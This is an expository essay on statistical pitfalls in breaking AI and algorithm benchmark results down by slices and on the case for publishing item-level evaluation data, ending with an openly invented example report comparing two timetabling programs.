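A subset of instances that share a feature value, such as the crowded ones, is a *slice*. A 95% confidence interval shows how far a slice's success rate could be off by chance. The method that produces it captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. For a success rate p on n instances, one common version, Wilson's, is

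(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

This gives 74% to 89% for 83 of 100, and 58% to 92% for 16 of 20. The second interval contains the first, so the results are no evidence that crowding matters, but they don't rule out a large effect either. Measuring a rate near 80% to within five percentage points takes about 250 instances.

The simpler formula p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n) is unreliable on small slices. For 20 successes out of 20, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's gives 84% to 100%. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) cites 2025 work showing that standard intervals of this kind fail on small benchmarks.

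If two programs run on the same instances, their intervals can overlap even when one program is clearly better. Suppose Program 1 solves 80 of 100 instances and Program 2 solves 70, which gives intervals of 71% to 87% and 60% to 78%. If Program 1 alone solves 12 instances and Program 2 alone solves 2, equally good programs would produce a split at least that uneven about 1% of the time. If the counts are 30 and 20, the figure is about 20%. The averages are the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires the results on individual instances.

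These calculations treat every result as independent. Five runs on one problem are not five independent results, because a model that solves a problem once will probably solve it again. With n problems, m runs of each and a correlation ρ between runs of the same problem, the results are worth about

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. On a programming benchmark, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.95. At those values, 100 results from five runs on 20 problems are worth 21 to 30 independent ones. Near-copies among the tested systems cause the same trouble. The 1,000 language models that Paquin and Jain studied include only 869 distinct ones, and only 50 combinations of model family and size.

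Whether extra runs help also depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of the agency's guidance on statistical models for evaluation, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the benchmark) from generalised accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). If a model always gives the same answers, one run gives its exact benchmark accuracy. If that is 83% on 100 questions, its generalised accuracy could still be anywhere from 74% to 89%.

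For generalised accuracy, the variance of the average is

B/n + W/(nm),

where B is the variance between questions and W the variance between answers to the same question. For benchmark accuracy only the second term counts. At 83% on 100 questions, the standard error with one run each is 3.8 points. Ten runs each would reduce it to 1.2 points if all the variation were within questions, but would not reduce it at all if it were all between them. Two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, on both of which a set of models averaged about 83%, differ in this way. NIST found that answers to the same question were more consistent on a task about tables than on one about logical fallacies, while performance varied more from question to question. Extra runs would therefore help more on the fallacies, and extra questions more on the tables.

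Evaluators can also mistake the confidence interval of a mean for the range of the data. Alipour, Muñoz and Smith-Miles (2022), in *Enhanced instance space analysis for the maximum flow problem*, compared four algorithms that calculate how much of a commodity, such as water, can flow through a network. On the networks where the algorithm Hi_PR did well, the 95% confidence interval for the mean number of connections per node was 4.8 to 6.1. They recommend Hi_PR for networks within that range. But the interval only estimates the mean. With enough data it would shrink almost to a point, even if Hi_PR did well on networks with anywhere from 2 to 50 connections per node.

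### Many slices

If an evaluator tests 20 slices at the 5% level, the tests are independent, and no slice really differs, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The slice with the lowest score also tends to look worse than it is. If a program's true success rate is 80% on every slice and each of the 20 slices has 20 instances, there is a 48% chance that at least one slice scores 60% or lower.

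The simplest protection is to name a few slices before looking at the results. If that is no longer possible, the significance threshold can be corrected for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by that number, so with 20 tests and a 5% threshold, each p-value must be at most 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5% but misses many real effects. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the second smallest with 2 × 5%/20, and so on, then accepts every result up to the largest p-value that meets its threshold. If the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.009 and the rest are above 0.05, Bonferroni accepts one finding and Benjamini-Hochberg accepts four.

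Alipour and colleagues ran 24 tests, one for each combination of six features and four algorithms, and 21 had p-values below 0.05. A Bonferroni correction for 24 tests lowers the threshold to 0.0021, and 17 of the 21 results still meet it. The four that don't include the link between an algorithm called P2R and how unevenly connections are spread over a network (p = 0.033).

A more convincing check is to collect new instances for the suspicious slice and test only on those. If the slice stood out by chance, its rate will probably move back towards the average.

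Statistical models can also make small slices less erratic by pooling information. In a simple version, the estimate for a slice is a weighted average of its own rate and the overall rate, with the weight on its own rate equal to

n / (n + v/t).

Here v is the variance of single results and t is the variance of true rates between slices. Suppose the overall rate is 83%, so v is 0.141, and true rates typically differ from it by five percentage points, so t is 0.0025. A slice with 12 successes out of 20 then gets a weight of 0.26 and an estimate of 77% instead of 60%. If the slice has 120 successes out of 200, the weight is 0.78 and the estimate is 65%.

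NIST recommends considering a relative of this method, the generalised linear mixed model, which jointly estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model. For 22 language models on three benchmarks, it gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy to simpler methods, with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) advises against relying on a mixed model's single best estimate when data are sparse. It prefers Bayesian methods, which give a range of plausible values, or nonparametric methods, which assume less about how the data are distributed. On several benchmarks for AI agents, its Bayesian intervals were compatible with no true difference between the models.

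### Features that rise together

More data do not help if two features nearly always occur together. Suppose a timetabling program runs on 200 universities, and most of those with crowded rooms also employ many part-time teachers, who are available on only a few days:

| | Many part-time staff | Few part-time staff | Solved overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded | 45 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 53% |
| Roomy | 5 of 10 | 72 of 90 | 77% |
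| Solved overall | 50% | 80% | |

An evaluator who measured only crowding would conclude that it lowers the program's score by 24 points. Within each column, however, crowding makes no difference, and the whole gap comes from part-time staff. But the evidence for this depends on the two cells with ten universities each, whose intervals are 49% to 94% and 24% to 76%.

The same shortage affects a regression that includes both features. If their correlation is r, the variance of each estimated effect is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be with uncorrelated features. In the example, r is 0.8, so the variance is 2.8 times as large. At 0.95 it is about ten times as large, and the evaluator would need about ten times as many universities for the same precision. A map may hide the problem, because the software of Smith-Miles and Muñoz keeps only one feature from each group of correlated features. If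 it keeps crowding, the map will show failures where rooms are crowded but will not show part-time staffing.

In a controlled test of whether crowding is the cause, the evaluator takes the 90 universities with both properties, adds rooms to each until none is crowded, leaves the teachers' availability unchanged, and runs the program again. If it still solves about 45, crowding was not the cause and building more rooms won't help. If it solves about 72, crowding was the cause. Testing every combination of the two properties (a factorial design) would also show whether they interact.

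If a generator never varies a property, its instances cannot show whether that property affects performance. Some generators of maximum flow problems, for example, use fixed limits on how much each connection can carry. When Alipour and colleagues varied these limits, they found differences that network size alone could not explain. Depending on the highest limit, algorithms could solve some huge networks of one family much faster than medium-sized ones.

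Parts of algorithms can also vary together. Alipour and colleagues argue by elimination that the main differences between their four algorithms come from how each searches for a path through the network. For example, they rule out the rules for labelling nodes because two algorithms with different labelling rules perform similarly. This reasoning would miss a labelling rule that matters only with a particular search method. Exchanging one part at a time, as Hooker and Vinay did with branching rules, would be a better test.

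### Choices behind the map

Anyone who draws an instance space has to decide what counts as good performance. In the maximum flow study, an algorithm is good on an instance if its running time is within 5% of the fastest, and an instance is hard if fewer than 55% of the algorithms are good on it. Suppose the four algorithms take 1.00, 1.10, 1.20 and 1.30 seconds on an instance. Only one is good, so the instance counts as hard, even though every algorithm solves it within 1.3 seconds. Most of the study's instances were hard by this definition, but earlier researchers had considered the same families easy.

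Alipour and colleagues reply that those researchers never defined "easy", and that different definitions lead to different conclusions. They chose a margin of 5% because running times are noisy. Smith-Miles and Muñoz, who allowed no margin in their timetabling study, point out that later analyses could allow one. The replies are reasonable, but readers still can't tell which regions depend on the margin. An evaluator can redraw the map with margins of, say, 0%, 5% and 20%, and trust only the regions that appear every time.

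Another objection is that two dimensions cannot hold all the information in the features. *E-APR* (2020), a study of programs that repair software automatically, measured the loss by the share of the features' variance that the two axes retain. For example, seven standardised features have a total variance of 7, so two axes with variances of 3 and 1.5 retain 64% of it. This does not show whether the lost 36% mattered for performance. To find out, an evaluator can train the same kind of model once on the map's coordinates and once on all the features. If the second model predicts performance much better on held-out instances, the map has lost relevant information. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) offers measures that help determine whether a misleading layout comes from the data or from the projection method.

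Other projections can retain more of the relevant information. In *Evolutionary Approaches to Improving the Layouts of Instance-Spaces*, Sim and Hart used 950 instances of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. They evolved formulas that turn 17 features into two coordinates, rewarding those that placed instances with the same winning solver close together. They predicted the winner for each held-out instance from the nearest known instances on the map. The median accuracy was 97%, against 85% with principal component analysis. Their results imply that always predicting the more frequent winner would be right 80% of the time, so the gap is larger than it looks.

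This is weaker evidence against the current software, which has replaced principal component analysis for the final map with a method that takes performance into account. Sim and Hart did not test that method. They also concede that their own layouts are harder to read, because many instances are sometimes placed on the same spot. That is acceptable for selecting a solver, but it makes the map much less useful for understanding the solvers.

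The three-dimensional maps by Simpson and colleagues keep the easy-to-read straight-line trends. The maps also revealed strengths in some anomaly detectors, but the extra dimension may not explain all of them, because the researchers also introduced a new way to draw footprints.

The choice of instances can distort the map too. Suppose a suite has ten instances for each combination of a low or high feature value with a low or high result. The correlation between feature and result is 0. If someone adds 80 near-copies of the instances that are high in both, it rises to 0.4, enough to pass the software's threshold of 0.3 for keeping a feature. Over-represented instances also affect the projection and the prediction models. Alipour and colleagues, who had expanded their collection from 8,508 to 25,401 instances, therefore thin it out before the analysis:

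1. They call two instances similar if the distance between their lists of features is at most θ.
2. If the same algorithms do well on both, they remove one of the two.
3. If different algorithms do well on them, they flag the conflict, because the features fail to explain it.
4. They measure how evenly the remaining unflagged instances are spread, using 1 minus the standard deviation of the distances to the nearest neighbour divided by the mean distance. If half of the distances are 0.5 and half are 1.5, the value is 0.5.
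5. They choose the smallest θ for which this value is at least 0.5, so that they keep as many instances as possible.

Alipour and colleagues thin out similar instances before selecting features and again afterwards, since dropping features changes the distances between instances. Which of two similar instances is kept depends on their order in the list, though they noticed no significant effect in practice. They suggest keeping real instances over artificial ones. Thinning suits studying how features affect performance, but it removes any information about how common each kind of instance is.

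### Missing and unsuitable features

After thinning, 37% of the maximum flow instances conflicted with a similar one. Alipour and colleagues take this as a sign that important features are missing. They also point out that two of the algorithms, PAR and P2R, behave very similarly. A small difference in running time can push either of them across the 5% margin, so some of the conflicts may come from the margin itself.

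The prediction models give another sign of trouble (all figures in per cent):

| Algorithm | Instances with good results | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of always giving the more common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi_PR | 8.1 | 81.9 | 91.9 |
| PAR | 23.7 | 70.2 | 76.3 |
| P2R | 17.2 | 80.4 | 82.8 |
| Pseudo_Hi_FIFO | 75.2 | 81.5 | 75.2 |

Alipour and colleagues consider these accuracies acceptable, but three of the four models are less accurate than always giving the same answer. These models still have some use. When the Hi_PR model predicts a good result, it is right 28% of the time, more than three times the base rate of 8%, but a user who chose Hi_PR on that basis would usually get a slow algorithm.

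A feature may also measure the wrong thing. GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, includes difficulty labels assigned by its question writers. NIST found that these labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 language models. The models may struggle with different questions than people do, or the labels may be wrong even for people. An evaluator who split the test by these labels could wrongly conclude that difficulty hardly affects performance.

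Some variation in results has nothing to do with the test instance. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) left 26.7% of the variance in results across language models unexplained after accounting for the benchmark, the model, the question, how each model fares on each question, and several other factors. New features of the questions are unlikely to explain much of this remainder, because the analysis already accounts for differences between questions. Some of it may come from randomness in how a model answers the same question from one run to the next. Its size also depends on the method of analysis. According to *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, linear models of pass-or-fail results overstate unexplained variance.

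### Similar graphs with different running times

The shortest-path study *Graph Instance Landscapes* tested how often running times differ between structurally similar graphs. It generated 150 random graphs, with 500 to 10,000 points and three densities, and 150 geometric graphs, which connect points that lie close together. It described each graph with 17 quickly computed features and grouped similar graphs automatically. Some groups contained all ten graphs from each of two or three generator settings. For those groups, the study compared the running times of four algorithms between the settings.

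If similarity guaranteed similar performance, the running times would rarely differ significantly. They did in 40 of 48 tests:

| Algorithm | Significant differences (of 12) |
|---|---|
| A* | 7 |
| Bidirectional Dijkstra | 10 |
| Dijkstra | 11 |
| DEQ | 12 |

The researchers did not correct for the number of tests, but chance alone would produce only two or three significant results in 48 tests. Thirty-two of the tests are also significant at the Bonferroni level of 0.05/48, so false positives cannot explain the finding.

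The researchers conclude that the features do not fully represent effects of scale. But the features include the numbers of points and edges, so the grouping may be the bigger problem. One group contained dense random graphs with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 points. These sizes are close together on a scale that runs to 10,000, but a graph with 2,000 points at that density has about a million edges, 16 times as many as one with 500, so an algorithm that examines most of the edges will take longer on it. The study therefore shows that membership of the same group is a poor guide to running time. To show that running times also differ between graphs with nearly identical features, it would have to compare close neighbours within a group. The tests do not measure how large a difference is, and the researchers describe their results as associations, not causes.

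### Patterns on new suites

The same study found that random graphs, geometric graphs and real road networks hardly overlap in their features. Even the sparsest random graphs with 500 points have about 25,000 edges, more than any of the 25 European city networks, though these have up to 16,223 points. A rule learned from the random graphs would be based on no examples similar to a city network. The researchers could not repeat their tests on the road networks because many groups contained only two or three road networks.

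Testing on held-out instances from the same suite is not enough to show that a pattern is real. Nikolikj and colleagues trained their model on other variants of every function, but its predictions for two held-out variants of one function were still off by 18% and 44%. They suggest checking whether the model relies on different features from one round of testing to the next, which would indicate that the selected features are unsuitable.

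Holding back a whole suite is a harder test. When Zhou and colleagues did this with language model benchmarks, ADeLe's predictions became less accurate but remained useful. The selector for the maximum clique problem also did fairly well on 34 graphs that mostly lay far from its training data. Features can therefore carry over to new data, but success on one suite does not show that they will.

Smith-Miles and Muñoz answer most of these objections by saying that instance space analysis is meant to be repeated. If a map has gaps or its models predict badly, the researcher adds instances, features or algorithms and runs the analysis again, until the map has no gaps and new features no longer change it. This can fix real faults, but each round is another chance to find a pattern by luck, so the researcher should set some instances aside from the start and use them only once, after the last round.

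### Checks in order

1. Before looking at the results, write down the slices to test and the definition of good performance.
2. Remove duplicates, and count repeated runs of one instance as one instance with a more precise result.
3. Give every slice its number of instances and a confidence interval.
4. Correct for the number of slices tested, including those that showed nothing.
5. Compare every prediction model with a constant answer.
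6. Change the threshold for good performance, the features and the projection, and see whether the pattern remains.
7. Look for other features that rise with the one in question, and change one of them while holding the rest fixed.
8. Test the finding on fresh instances, and if possible on a suite from a different source.

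## Reporting results so that others can break them down

Most of these checks need the result on every single instance, and usually only the evaluators have it. Burnell and colleagues want them to publish it. Their article in *Science* proposes four guidelines:

1. Report performance by the features that evaluators expect to matter or have shown to matter, and explain how and why any results were averaged.
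2. Build benchmarks that test specific abilities and vary the important features systematically, and annotate each instance with its features.
3. Publish everything recorded for each system on each instance, such as success or failure, response time and the steps taken, ideally with separate results for each run.
4. Publish information about each instance, including the correct answer and all annotated features.

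The last two guidelines let readers make their own breakdowns instead of seeing only the one a paper reports under the first. Burnell and colleagues point out that results for each instance are useful even if nobody has annotated features, as long as others can get the test data and measure features themselves. They mention a program that seemed excellent at recognising ships and horses in pictures but relied on the background and on watermarks, a feature its developers would hardly have thought to list beforehand.

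### How many papers share their results

Burnell and colleagues write that only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully report their results. The figure comes from *State of the Art* (Gundersen and Kjensmo, 2018), which examined 400 papers from two AI conferences held between 2013 and 2016. Of the 325 empirical papers, 12 shared their results. A paper counted if it shared the relevant intermediate and final output of the AI program (Gundersen, Gil and Aha, 2018, *On Reproducible AI*). The 4% therefore describes practice about a decade ago, and it counts papers that shared a program's output, which is not quite the same as its score on each instance.

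In a much larger recent count, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to read 56,800 papers from five conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. The count does not cover shared results, because the 12 known examples were too few to test whether the language model could recognise such papers.

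Two smaller surveys suggest that papers still rarely share results for individual test items. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (2026) covers 23 papers about tracing failures in software made up of many small services. Seven of them released results for individual cases for at least one method. Of the 21 papers whose files were accessible, none released these results for every method and dataset in its main comparison. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed language model (one stored in less memory) is as good as the original. None came with results for individual test items on the tasks the claim covered. Both samples are small, and neither is random.

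Singh also shows what readers lose. Two compressed versions of one model, made with the methods GPTQ and AWQ, solved 74.3% and 73.7% of 1,000 mathematics problems. They look interchangeable, but 9.1% of the problems were solved only by the GPTQ version and 8.5% only by the AWQ version. To show that two models' accuracies differ by less than a margin m, an evaluator needs about

n = (2.486 × √d / m)²

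items, where d is the share of items that exactly one of the models solves. If the models are in fact equally accurate, this gives a 60% chance of success. Singh puts the chance at 80%, but that is the chance of ruling out a large gap in one direction, and the evaluator has to rule it out in both. An 80% chance of doing so would require 2.927 in place of 2.486. With d = 0.177 and a margin of two percentage points, Singh's formula gives an n of about 2,730, so 1,000 problems were too few even for a 60% chance. A reader who has only the two averages doesn't know d. Treating the two runs as independent means replacing d with 2p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. For p = 0.74 this is 0.38, and n rises to about 5,900.

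### Standard releases and shared formats

In *Position* (April 2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues argued that a science of AI evaluation requires data on individual items. A later version of the paper, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), proposes that evaluators release these data in a standard form whenever law and ethics allow. Every evaluation already produces these data, but evaluators routinely discard them after calculating the average. Without them, nobody can check whether a benchmark measures what its makers say it does.

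One of the paper's examples is a test of simple deduction. In a typical item, a model must work out what Emily is afraid of, given that wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf. When the researchers grouped items by how models performed on them, the result was nearly the same as grouping them by correct answer. One group contained only items with the answer "sheep", and another almost only items with the answer "wolf". The score therefore partly reflects which animal a model tends to name, much like the "Yes" and "No" patterns that Luo and colleagues found in BIG-Bench Hard.

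Item-level data can also reveal faulty questions. For each MMLU question, the researchers correlated models' success on it with their scores on the rest of the test. The correlation was 0.84 for one question but near zero or negative for others, on which some otherwise strong models did worse than weak ones. Questions with such low correlations may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key.

To show that standard releases are feasible, the researchers built a repository called OpenEval. Its records have three levels:

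- The item, with an identifier, the name and version of its benchmark, the original question and the reference answers.
- Each response to the item, with the model, its settings, the exact input it received and its output.
- Each score for the response, with the metric used. One response can have several scores.

Keeping the model's output lets others grade it again, which can change the score considerably. Singh raised one model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 23.2% to 56.6% just by changing the rule that extracts the final answer from the output.

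OpenEval holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items, about 15% of the number it would hold if every model had answered every item once. Each item's record can include tags that describe the whole benchmark, but it has no dedicated field for the features of that item. Anyone with ratings such as ADeLe's demand levels would have to keep them in a separate file and match them to items by identifier.

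A single paper can release its results in a simpler form. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026), for example, comes with one file for each pair of benchmark and model. Each line holds an item's identifier, its text, the correct answer, and whether the model answered correctly under each of 26 test settings. An ordinary processor can recalculate every number in the paper from these files in about ten seconds.

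Combining releases from many sources is harder, because each evaluation program saves its results differently. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a common format and converters for three widely used programs. For each run, one file records who carried it out, which model they tested, the settings and the scores. An optional second file has a line for each instance. By May 2026, contributors had supplied more than 200,000 aggregate results. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating these evaluations would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, even without the expensive tests of AI agents.

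They also reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared each score with the official records. On one benchmark, the official run and the rerun used different examples. On another, the official records for one family of models contained only empty answers, all scored as zero. Someone who saw only the average would have concluded that these models could not do the task.

The format accepts incomplete records because requiring complete ones would exclude most existing results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a website that uses this format and shows what is missing. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Readers can use the site to see the score for a named part of a benchmark, such as the algebra problems in a mathematics test. To split the algebra problems further, say by length,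 they would still need the results for each problem.

### Advice from government evaluators

Canada's AI safety institute published AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* for an international network of government bodies that test AI. It asks evaluators to be as open as they safely can, and at a minimum to provide:

- the purpose of the evaluation and the uses it is meant to inform
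- the method, including the metrics, the data and the reasons for choosing them
- the version and settings of the model
- limitations and uncertainty, in almost all cases with confidence intervals
- any conflicts of interest.

Much of this is missing from the records that Reuel and colleagues collected, so following the advice would be a clear improvement. But the network does not ask for results on each instance or for results broken down by properties of the instances. The closest it comes is asking evaluators to describe the test data, including the kinds of task, the languages, and whether any answers depend on time or place. An evaluator who states that a fifth of the questions are in French and publishes one average with its interval could meet every point on the list, but a hospital in Quebec would still not know how well the model answers in French.

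The advice also warns that scores of 83 and 87 out of 100 may not show that one model is better than the other. Checking this properly requires each model's results on every question, which the network does not request.

### Reasons to withhold items

The most common objection is contamination. If developers train a model on published test questions, its score no longer shows how it would do on new ones. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that developers can filter out test questions more easily if they know what the questions are, and that outsiders can check the responses for signs of contamination. This only helps with developers who want to avoid the problem. The paper also accepts safeguards: keeping some items private, giving access only to registered researchers, or delaying publication until after a round of testing. It acknowledges that nobody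 has yet shown how well these would work together in practice.

The AAIMES Network recommends keeping part of every test set private. It thinks this part has to be large because developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training. Evaluators can then compare scores on the public and private parts, but they need to know the features of the items to interpret the difference. Suppose a model solves 95% of easy items and 45% of hard ones, and has seen none of them before. If 30% of the public items and 50% of the private ones are hard, it scores 80% on the public part and 70% on the private part. This gap looks like contamination, but it comes entirely from the different shares of hard items.

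Some test items, such as questions about making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, are dangerous to publish. The network advises evaluators to describe how they created and checked a dataset of such items, and to share metadata and perhaps synthetic examples instead of the questions. It also advises them to share successful methods of getting around a model's safeguards with the developer and trusted government bodies, but not with the public.

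Privacy can also be a reason not to release results for each instance, for example when the instances are patients' scans. Burnell and colleagues accept that some results can't be released, but note that medicine and psychology have made progress on sharing data despite such concerns. Removing the scans may not be enough, since a patient's exact age, hospital and rare diagnosis could together identify them. Reporting age in broad groups would reduce this risk but make the breakdown coarser.

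In all these cases, an evaluator can release part of the data. How much others can do depends on which part:

| What the evaluator releases | What others can do |
|---|---|
| Averages for each kind of item | Calculate an average for their own mix |
| Features and scores of each item, without its text | Form new slices and compare systems item by item |
| The text and the systems' outputs as well | Measure new features, check the answer key and grade again |

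With the second option, outsiders have to trust the evaluator's features. If a hidden property such as a watermark explains the results, they can't discover it.

The remaining objection is that this takes work. Saving the results takes little effort because the evaluation has already produced them, but somebody has to convert, check and store the files. Annotating features can take much longer, though language models can now do part of it. Burnell and colleagues suggest weighing this effort against the harm a failure could cause, so a medical system deserves more of it than a film recommender. They also mention that researchers may fear others will find flaws in their systems or publish the next finding before they do. Requirements from journals and funders could help, as could identifiers that let others cite a set of results and credit its authors.

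### A model report

An invented comparison of two timetabling programs could read as follows.

A group of 100 universities wants to buy one of two timetabling programs for all its members. Its staff ran each program at its default settings for ten minutes on one timetabling problem from each of 300 universities. A program succeeded if it produced a timetable without clashes. Neither supplier paid for the test. Before the runs, the staff chose two features: whether a university has more than 100 courses, and whether lectures fill more than 90% of its room slots.

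Program 1 succeeds on 84% of instances and Program 2 on 81%. These averages weight each kind of instance by its share among the group's members. Program 1's lead of 3 points has a 95% interval from −2 to 8, so the averages do not show which program is better. The unweighted averages are 79.3% and 79.7%. They differ from the weighted ones because large, crowded universities are more common in the test than in the group.

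| Kind of university | Share of members (%) | Instances | Program 1 (%) | Program 2 (%) | Lead of Program 1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few courses, roomy | 50 | 120 | 90 | 85 | 5 (−2 to 12) |
| Few courses, crowded | 20 | 60 | 80 | 75 | 5 (−7 to 17) |
| Many courses, roomy | 25 | 80 | 85 | 80 | 5 (−5 to 15) |
| Many courses, crowded | 5 | 40 | 35 | 70 | −35 (−53 to −17) |

Program 1 fails on most large, crowded universities. Of the 40 in the test, Program 1 alone solved 2 and Program 2 alone solved 16. This difference remains statistically significant after correcting for the fact that four kinds of university were tested. The staff have not tested whether adding rooms would help, so another property of these universities may be the cause. If the leads in the table are accurate, Program 1 has the higher average in any group where fewer than one in eight universities are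 large and crowded.

The test included no universities with several campuses or with more than 400 courses, so the results do not apply to them. The test also does not show how either program would perform with more than ten minutes or other settings.

A public file has one line for each of the 300 instances, with an identifier, the number of courses, the percentage of room slots in use, and each program's result and running time. The timetables are available for 260 universities. The other 40 did not want to publish their teachers' working hours, so the file contains only the features and results for them.
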